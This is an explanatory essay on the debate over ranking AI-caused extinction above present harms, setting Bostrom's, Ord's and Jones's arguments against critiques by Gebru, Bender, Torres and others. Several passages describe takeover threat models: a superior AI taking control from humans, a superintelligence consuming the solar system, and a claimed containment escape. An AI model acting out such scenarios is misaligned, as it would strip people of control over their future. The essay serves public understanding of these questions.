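# AI ethics scholars' case against ranking AI extinction above present harms

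## Why some rankings put AI extinction first

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and about how much attention that possibility deserves compared with other dangers. Some scientists, philosophers and company leaders rank extinction caused by AI among the gravest threats of the century, equal to or above nuclear war and pandemics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres reject that ranking because they think it puts a speculative danger ahead of climate change and present harms. Present harms are the damage that AI systems and their makers already do: exploited labour, biased decisions, polluted information, heavy use of resources and concentrated power. The dispute gained wide public attention in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but the reasoning behind the ranking is decades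 older and comes from moral philosophy.

### Existential risk and survivable catastrophe

The central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they reach and how badly they affect each one. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its outcome could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest example, but the permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny would also qualify, even though people would survive.

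Any disaster from which humanity can recover falls outside the definition, however many people it kills. Bostrom calls such dangers "endurable", and his examples include moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity, severe recessions and a world war fought with conventional weapons. He adds that the word does not mean acceptable or minor. Climate change counts as existential only in an extreme form, a self-reinforcing warming such as may have happened on Venus. Bostrom listed eleven routes to sudden extinction in rough order of probability and put that scenario last.

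That list did not put AI first either. It put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in the form of tiny self-replicating machines, first, nuclear war second, and a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) fourth. The definition alone only places existential dangers above endurable ones. Which existential danger ranks first depends on how probable each one is, and the probabilities of events that have never happened are matters of judgement.

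### The 2023 statement and Ord's table

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. The word "alongside" puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, not ahead of them, so the statement claims less than its critics sometimes suppose.

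The statement does not mention climate change. Two signatories, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock, had spent their careers on the subject, so people who took warming seriously could evidently still sign. Readers noticed the omission at once. In the comments under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on a web forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), one person argued that AI is more like biological and nuclear danger than climate change, because fewer actors control it and the harm could come abruptly. Others thought the omission was tactical, since many people who would sign a sentence about pandemics might refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. These were outsiders' guesses about the organisers' motives.

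The statement's organisers denied that anyone had to choose between extinction and nearer problems. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and industry must address the immediate risks of malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment while also confronting the danger to human existence. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans surveyed agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked a new sample for reasons, the most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. Another 23% of those who disagreed did not believe that AI would cause extinction.

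In *The Precipice* (2020), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord went further than the statement by estimating the probability that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
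| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figure for AI is the product of two guesses. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he gave about a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would then remain in charge of its future. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%. The second guess draws on a comparison with other animals. Humans decide what becomes of orangutans and blackbirds because humans think, communicate and work together better than they do, and a more capable machine would take that advantage away. In an older and cruder illustration by Bostrom, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem,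 and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Neither guess is based on a record of past cases. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could put engineered pandemics level with AI or above it, because his figure for AI is only about three times higher. They could not put nuclear war or climate change above AI, because his figure for AI is a hundred times higher than either. Larger errors could, and the method does not rule them out. The table also covers more than extinction. The 1 in 10 for AI includes a future in which people survive but machines hold power permanently and people have no say.

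In a February 2024 talk, Ord restated his main risk estimates and said none had changed much, though the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He said the AI scenario at the centre of his book no longer applied directly, because language models were trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong and were not inherently agents pursuing goals. But he expected people to build agents out of them, as companies since have, and worried that competition among the largest technology firms would push laboratories into riskier releases.

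### Why extinction comes first

People recover from most disasters and learn from them. Societies improved their fire codes, vaccines and reactor designs by trial and error, often after many deaths, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* builds on this point to put survival before technology, poverty or political reform, because a civilisation that survives can still try to solve its other problems. On this view, even someone who cares most about injustice or the climate has a reason to put survival first.

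Extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of civilisation's whole history. This intuition underlies longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

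Defenders of the ranking expect the main dangers to come from human inventions. They point out that *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural events such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. The same reasoning doesn't apply to engineered viruses or superintelligent machines, because humanity has no long record of surviving them. Ord estimates a far higher risk from engineered pandemics than from natural ones because evolution does not favour a germ that kills every host, but a weapons programme or a murderous cult might try to make one.

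Bostrom argues that a danger counts as a risk for as long as people cannot rule it out, so sceptics cannot dismiss AI extinction just because nobody has shown it to be likely. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the people deciding whether to go ahead did not yet know that. Reassuring calculations can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The real figure is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This is a reason to avoid excessive confidence, but it does not give a probability for AI extinction, and someone could use the same argument to defend a danger they had made up.

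The remaining reason is neglect. Where few people work on a problem, one more person can often achieve more than in a crowded field. In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed on extinction, which he attributed partly to the subject's speculative nature and partly to a dislike of depressing topics. Wiblin and colleagues cite an example from Ord's book, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ warfare and had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. For AI, this reason has weakened faster than the others. By early 2024 Ord could point to new safety institutes in Britain and the United States and to a declaration on AI risk signed by 28 countries and the European Union. More than 2,000 people later signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, as The Daily Beast reported in *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could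 Trigger Human Extinction*.

### The expected-value calculation

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so a one in ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives. To apply this to extinction, Bostrom first estimates how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 years of human life. At about a century per life, that is 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. Bostrom treats this as the conservative figure. An estimate that includes space settlement and minds running on computers is at least 10^54 years of experience.

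Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, or one millionth of a percentage point. With 10^16 future lives at stake, it saves an expected 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves an expected 80. Suppose the same money could instead save a thousand people from malaria with certainty. The malaria programme then saves more than twelve times as many lives as the extinction project if only living people count, but the extinction project saves 100,000 times as many if future people are included.

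That reversal comes entirely from counting future people fully. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He reasons from these premises that one might prefer even the tiniest reduction in existential risk to saving a billion lives for certain. He therefore advises maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though he offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. The critics object to this whole way of counting lives.

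When the probability of extinction is not tiny, the expected number of deaths is large even among people now alive. A 1% chance of extinction within their lifetimes means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Germany.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, living people only | Expected lives saved, with 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
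| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 trillion |

The economist Charles Jones has made a case for spending heavily to reduce AI extinction risk that counts only the people alive today. Jones's draft of January 2025 notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of national output a year. The draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of output annually is justified in most of the model's scenarios, even with no value placed on future people. The argument depends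 on whether the risk is that large and whether the spending would reduce it.

Counting future people affects the ranking even when the probability of extinction is high, because it changes how much a survivable disaster counts relative to extinction. A 2% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild, amounts to 80 million expected deaths, the same as a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who counts only the living would rank the two dangers equally. In a table like Ord's, the war would count only to the extent that it made a later, permanent catastrophe more likely. Ord thinks such effects are large, and attributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century to wars between great powers. Climate change ranks lower for the same reason, since most of the suffering that scientists expect from it is survivable in Bostrom's sense.

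### The three critics

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works outside the large technology companies.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that paper with Gebru and others. On the day of the 2023 statement, she described talk of extinction as a way for "AI bros" to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and wasteful energy use (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

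Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, wrote about existential risk as a longtermist before becoming one of longtermism's fiercest opponents.

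## The case for putting present harms first

Bender and Gebru, with colleagues, set out much of their case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), two years before the public dispute over extinction. They examined large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In 2019 the largest model on their list had about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By early 2021 the largest had 1.57 trillion. They asked whether anyone needed models of that size and who would bear the costs.

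### What the 2021 paper warned of

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first addresses environmental harm, citing an estimate that developing a single translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That estimate covers an automated search through possible designs, so an ordinary training run would emit far less. Training BERT, a widely used Google model, took roughly as much energy as one flight across America.

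"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers both how much large language models harm the environment and who suffers from that harm. The Maldives are likely to be under water by 2100, and floods had recently affected 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building models comparable to the large English ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Wealthy English speakers got most of the benefit, while people who would never use the models bore some of the harm from a warmer climate.

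"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that size alone does not make a collection of web text representative of humanity. OpenAI gathered the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, a discussion site where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Crude filtering could make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, which excluded pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. A model trained on the remaining text can repeat its prejudices, and the model's output may then end up in the next model's training data.

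The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a program that strings words together according to how likely they are to co-occur, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning because they assume that a fluent sentence comes from someone who means it. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew.

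None of these dangers requires a machine with goals of its own. The paper also discussed possible future harm. Researchers had shown that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and Bender and colleagues inferred that extremists might use such text to recruit people, though they cited no case of this happening. Their inference still required far fewer steps than the one from today's software to human extinction, because GPT-3 already existed and anyone with access could test it.

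They urged developers to collect only as much data as they could document and to consult the people a system might hurt. They also suggested watermarks, which are hidden signals that would let others detect machine-made text.

### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic dangers from technology, published an open letter. In it, the institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. In the letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing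 their research* reported that the letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support and that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (2023) objected to the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. Mitchell had appeared on the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The four wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that the letter directed attention to imaginary minds.

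They named three groups of harm that they said the letter ignored:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms.
- Synthetic media (text, images and sound that software generates) reproduce oppression and endanger the supply of reliable information.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

The complaint about omissions is only partly fair. The letter did ask whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and it said AI would disrupt economies and democracy. But it presented these as future dangers and did not discuss the workers AI companies were already exploiting or the artists whose work they had already taken. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

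The statement called for rules requiring companies to always make clear when media is synthetic, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. It also called for giving a say to the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, migrants who face automated surveillance at borders, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from screening the output of generative systems.

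The authors accepted the letter's proposal for watermarks and for systems that trace where media come from, which matched their own 2021 recommendations. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide how far AI goes, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either. But they rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to ever larger models, as if the only choice were how fast to build them. In their view, companies were choosing to build them for profit and could choose otherwise.

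The statement does not mention climate change.

### Climate change and the test of total extinction

The critics made the comparison with climate change elsewhere. The 2021 paper treated warming as something that AI developers make worse, and DAIR did the same when it responded to the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the institute, called that statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and listed "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption" among the concrete harms. If that is right, a company that builds ever larger models to study their dangers is also making climate change worse.

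Some AI leaders reply that the technology will more than make up for its environmental harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that the benefits for the climate would far outweigh the energy used. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, ask what happens if the promised breakthroughs, such as commercial fusion power, arrive too late or solve the energy problem but not the demand for water.

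In Duran's podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change won't kill every human but AI can. She was speaking eleven years later, and his version may differ. But the reasoning she attributes to him is common, and it matches Bostrom's distinction between terminal and endurable disasters.

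The test's only threshold is whether a danger could kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that warming were certain to kill a billion people over a century, after which the survivors rebuilt, and that another danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The other danger's expected death toll is 8 million, and warming's is 125 times larger. The test still ranks the other danger first, because a billion deaths do not reach the threshold. Drowned countries, famines and the loss of most other species do not reach it either.

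If Gebru remembers the wording correctly, Musk also held the two dangers to different standards, judging climate change by what it will do and AI by what it could do. Runaway warming of the kind Bostrom described could, in principle, kill everyone too. A prediction that AI *will* kill everyone needs evidence that this is likely, and Musk's remark includes none.

Defenders of the ranking set the threshold at extinction because they count the loss of all future generations. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects to what this implies about people alive now. In remarks quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe. In her view, waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire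 world" implies that the others don't matter until then. Extinction would kill those people too, and one can fear it without disregarding them. Her point is stronger as a warning about which problems get worked on first, because if a danger gets attention only once it threatens everyone, the people it hurts first will wait longest for help.

### Numbers for events that have never happened

Loi and colleagues wrote their paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they criticise the "false precision" of the arithmetic that puts extinction above everything else.

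Expected-value calculations work best with probabilities measured over many trials, as with coin flips. Nobody can run repeated trials of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers therefore ask experts for their opinions and use them in the calculation as if they were measurements. Once the calculation includes future generations, someone can use it to dismiss a violation of human rights as comparatively unimportant, even though it relies on a guessed probability.

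Loi and colleagues suspect that the method also favours dangers with simple stories. A misaligned machine killing everyone is a short chain of events and fairly easy to model. They consider a longer chain comparably plausible, in which governments violate human rights, democracy erodes, countries stop cooperating, and humanity can no longer deal with threats to its existence, but they say longtermists give it far less attention. They acknowledge that only empirical research could establish how common the bias is. Ord's estimates are a partial counterexample, because he tried to count the indirect effects of war between great powers.

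A comparison of expected lives leaves out some moral views, even though it can look neutral. Followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, for example, believe each person has a dignity that no amount of benefit to others can outweigh, and the comparison has no way to express that dignity as a number.

The objection is strongest against arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous future populations. It is weaker against an argument like Jones's, which counts only people alive today and needs a risk of around 1%. That figure is still a judgement, but governments often have to prepare for wars and new diseases without reliable frequencies. As Bostrom argued, uncertainty also doesn't entitle sceptics to dismiss the danger. But the objection does show that such probability estimates are a poor basis for telling people that their present injuries rank below a future danger.

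### Who answers for what software does

Saying that "the AI" discriminated against a tenant or took a person's job leaves out the company that built the system and the manager who bought it. Bender and Gebru object that such wording hides who is responsible. In 2021 they and their colleagues warned that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. Two years later they argued that describing software as a mind wrongly attributes agency to it, and that responsibility belongs to the builders. In the case of the mistranslated greeting, the translation program cannot be held accountable, but Facebook chose to offer the translation and the police chose to make the arrest.

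In their view, talk of extinction takes the same habit further by presenting a future machine as the culprit and the companies building it as humanity's protectors. Bender described job losses differently in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She spoke of people losing work "because their boss says a machine can do their job", which attributes the decision to the boss. She wanted policymakers to listen to those workers and to people with data centres in their communities, and she asked regulators to look at harm to the environment, labour, education and healthcare.

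Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). In its sixth chapter, they discuss "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect it to bring abundance. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's description of the two camps as "two sides of the same coin". Bender and Hanna argue that both camps believe AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people act wisely. They call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney published their reading list in September 2026, when friends and relatives were asking them for reassurance. In it, they also recommend an essay disputing that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment" that summer.

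The coin metaphor fits company leaders better than it fits many of their opponents. Connor Leahy, who directs the campaign group ControlAI, told the news programme Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" as they would the building of a nuclear bomb. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, a reply to the charge of hype from the political left, reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar plan, a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the country has strict safety rules. People who want to outlaw a technology do not think it is inevitable, and a criminal ban holds its builders responsible.

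Calling software an agent does not have to excuse anyone. A dog's owner can be liable when the dog bites someone. Bender and Gebru are right that careless language can hide a company's decisions, but the danger does not depend on whether software has a mind, since a computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding anything.

Making builders liable for what their products do is a sensible answer to biased decisions, stolen work and false arrests, because victims can go to court afterwards. Nobody could sue after an extinction, though the fear of having to pay might still make a company more careful beforehand. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will therefore also want regulators to be able to stop a system before its release. The disclosure that Gebru and her co-authors asked for would help with both liability and regulation, since regulators cannot judge a system whose design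 and training data they have never seen.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Gebru argues that when AI companies warn that their own product might kill everyone, the warning also advertises it, because a product capable of ending the world must be extraordinarily powerful. She also sees in the warning a bid for control. She told Duran the message is that the right people will bring utopia if they are in charge of the machine, and that anyone else will bring an apocalypse. Bender and Hanna had made a related complaint in 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they contrasted end-of-days hype around AI firms with wrongful arrests, widening surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

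On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives such as Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were presenting faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She argued that they were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

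The White House agreement fits the part of her charge about self-policing, since companies can abandon a voluntary standard. Loi and colleagues add that talk of extinction might suit companies because it poses no near-term threat to profits. Either AI stays under control and the business continues, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. A rule on wages or stolen data would cost money this year. But so would a pause, and the ban that Sanders and Casar propose would end the companies' most ambitious projects, so whether a warning serves the industry depends on the rules that people attach to it.

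Marketing also doesn't explain why some people who issue these warnings quit their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI might wipe out humanity within years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that forecast is absurd. Yet in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against attacks on his character, noting that Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and could probably attest to what many people there think. In October, Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. A marketing campaign would be unlikely to ask the companies' own researchers to resign. Being sincere doesn't make these people right, and companies can still profit from their fear.

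Gebru's comments on the stock market show how hard the marketing charge can be to test. On 5 November 2026 she told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the company cannot have used the danger as an excuse for long. If warnings count as publicity when a company sells shares and as a pretext when it doesn't, neither outcome can count against the charge. Bender raised a concern on the day of the listing that is easier to check. She feared that the money flowing into the industry would buy influence over officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers. Lobbying records and the text of new laws can show whether that happens.

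## The TESCREAL paper and the replies to it

The hope of attracting customers or investors might explain why a company talks about extinction, but not why people set out to build AGI. In a paper for the online journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies were driving the race to build AGI, and why so many people in the field treated it as a goal that needed no defence. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists the three kinds of source they used: writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, journalists' investigations of its projects and funding, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

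### Seven overlapping movements

Gebru and Torres attributed the race to seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | The same aim, as pursued by the first organised transhumanist group in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Intelligent machines will improve themselves until they far surpass humans, an event called the singularity |
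| Cosmism (in its modern form) | Humanity's descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better and hold truer beliefs |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time |

The acronym began as shorthand for seven ideologies. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru in 2023, Torres explained that one influential person might have ties to most of them, and that listing them after every name had made the draft unmanageable. Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity and helped to found longtermism.

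Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as forms of transhumanism. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are more about how to think and whom to help. Gebru said these three don't have to involve transhumanism, though longtermists often seemed to share it. She saw in all seven ideologies a habit of choosing some measure of value and maximising it, as in the expected-value argument for putting extinction risk first.

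Gebru and Torres say the movements have the same origins and many of the same members. In their account, the movements also expect that AGI would solve every problem if it had the right values and would probably kill everyone if it had the wrong ones. Prominent people who warn of that danger still say the possible benefits are worth the risk.

The other two features are discriminatory attitudes and rich backers. As evidence of the attitudes, Gebru and Torres quote leading figures and point to those figures' preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. The backers on Jaiswal's list include Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune turned out to rest on fraud. Jaiswal reports that the listed backers have together put tens of billions of dollars into these movements.

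### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Galton's followers tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and stopping those they judged unfit from having any. Some twentieth-century eugenicists then asked why they should only improve humanity if they could go beyond it. The biologist Julian Huxley was among them, and the magazine Seen & Unseen calls him both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism.

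In the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within a single generation. Torres dates modern transhumanism to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when enthusiasts combined the older ambition with new technologies, including AI. The link to AGI is Ben Goertzel, who brought the term into use with a 2007 book and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru said reading Goertzel persuaded her that AGI was directly connected to eugenics, because he wanted AGI in order to create beings that were no longer human.

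In Gebru's account, concerns about existing AGI companies led people to found competing ones. Musk and Thiel helped fund DeepMind, whose explicit goal was AGI. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI because they did not trust anyone else to control the technology. People who thought OpenAI was not committed enough to effective altruism then left and founded Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from backers such as Bankman-Fried. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on this account, argues that the threat of an apocalypse drives members of these movements to try to develop AGI first.

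Transhumanists reject the comparison with eugenics, saying that enhancement would be a personal choice, whereas the eugenicists used coercion. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog replies that transhumanists stress choice when answering this charge, but much less when arguing that any rational person should want to become posthuman. Even if that is right, it shows a tension in transhumanism and has little bearing on effective altruists who don't want to become posthuman.

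The evidence about discriminatory attitudes has a similar limit. Quotations from well-known members show that some people hold such views, but not how common the views are. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's introduction to the paper, says these attitudes are widespread and result in systems that harm marginalised groups. Gebru and Bender gave a simpler explanation of biased systems in 2021, which is that models pick up prejudices from their training text. This can happen whatever the models' makers think about IQ.

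### Four harms of the race

Gebru and Torres's practical case against the AGI race starts with what they call unscoped systems, which are systems not built for a defined task. They say companies trying to create a machine that can do anything have released products whose proper uses nobody can specify, and that this makes the products unsafe.

The race also uses enormous resources, as Gebru and Bender warned in 2021. Gebru and Torres add that it takes those resources from the same marginalised people whom unsafe products and environmental damage hurt most.

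Their remaining complaints are about responsibility. They argue that describing software as if it were human helps its makers avoid blame for exploiting workers and deceiving users. Gebru's example in the Truthdig conversation was a Kenyan worker who spent five months filtering ChatGPT's output and said he had lost his family because of the mental toll. Gebru and Torres also write that a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation "while simultaneously creating unsafe products".

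If preventing extinction is the most important work, a company that claims to do it can treat an underpaid worker or a polluted town as a minor problem. Gebru gave the example of a billionaire accused of racial discrimination in his factory, who learns from longtermism that this is a small concern compared with saving humanity. Torres quoted Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the twentieth century were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom also called such events tragic for the people affected, but a donor who compares causes by their effect on humanity's whole future will still give present injuries very little weight.

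Ranking extinction above present harms does not have to lead people to build AGI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, notes that longtermism can motivate warnings about existential risk or make the pursuit of AGI seem necessary for humanity's future. Gebru and Torres's complaint about safety language applies to people who warn of extinction while building AGI, but not to those who want to ban it.

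### One label for many people

The best-known reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which the writer Ozy Brennan published in the magazine Asterisk in 2024. Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist community, wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

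Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. A critic who uses one name for all these people can then hold each responsible for what any of the others believes.

Gebru and Torres partly anticipated this. They wrote that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal" subscribes to them, and they accepted that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these movements. Their thesis is about the forces behind an industry, so it can hold even if some engineers have never heard of cosmism. Brennan mostly addresses Torres's other writing, which more often treats the movements as a single creed. But the concession also makes the paper less useful for judging individuals,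 because a person's fear of extinction does not show that they want to replace humanity.

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about what AGI is and about its goals and risks. Critics who trace all talk of AGI to one worldview can make it look more uniform than it is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the TESCREAL movements as distinct but overlapping communities, which fits the evidence better than treating them as a single movement.

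Brennan also argues that philosophy hardly matters to the dispute over climate change, because whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years. Brennan adds that if Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk from climate change is right, longtermists have a reason to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

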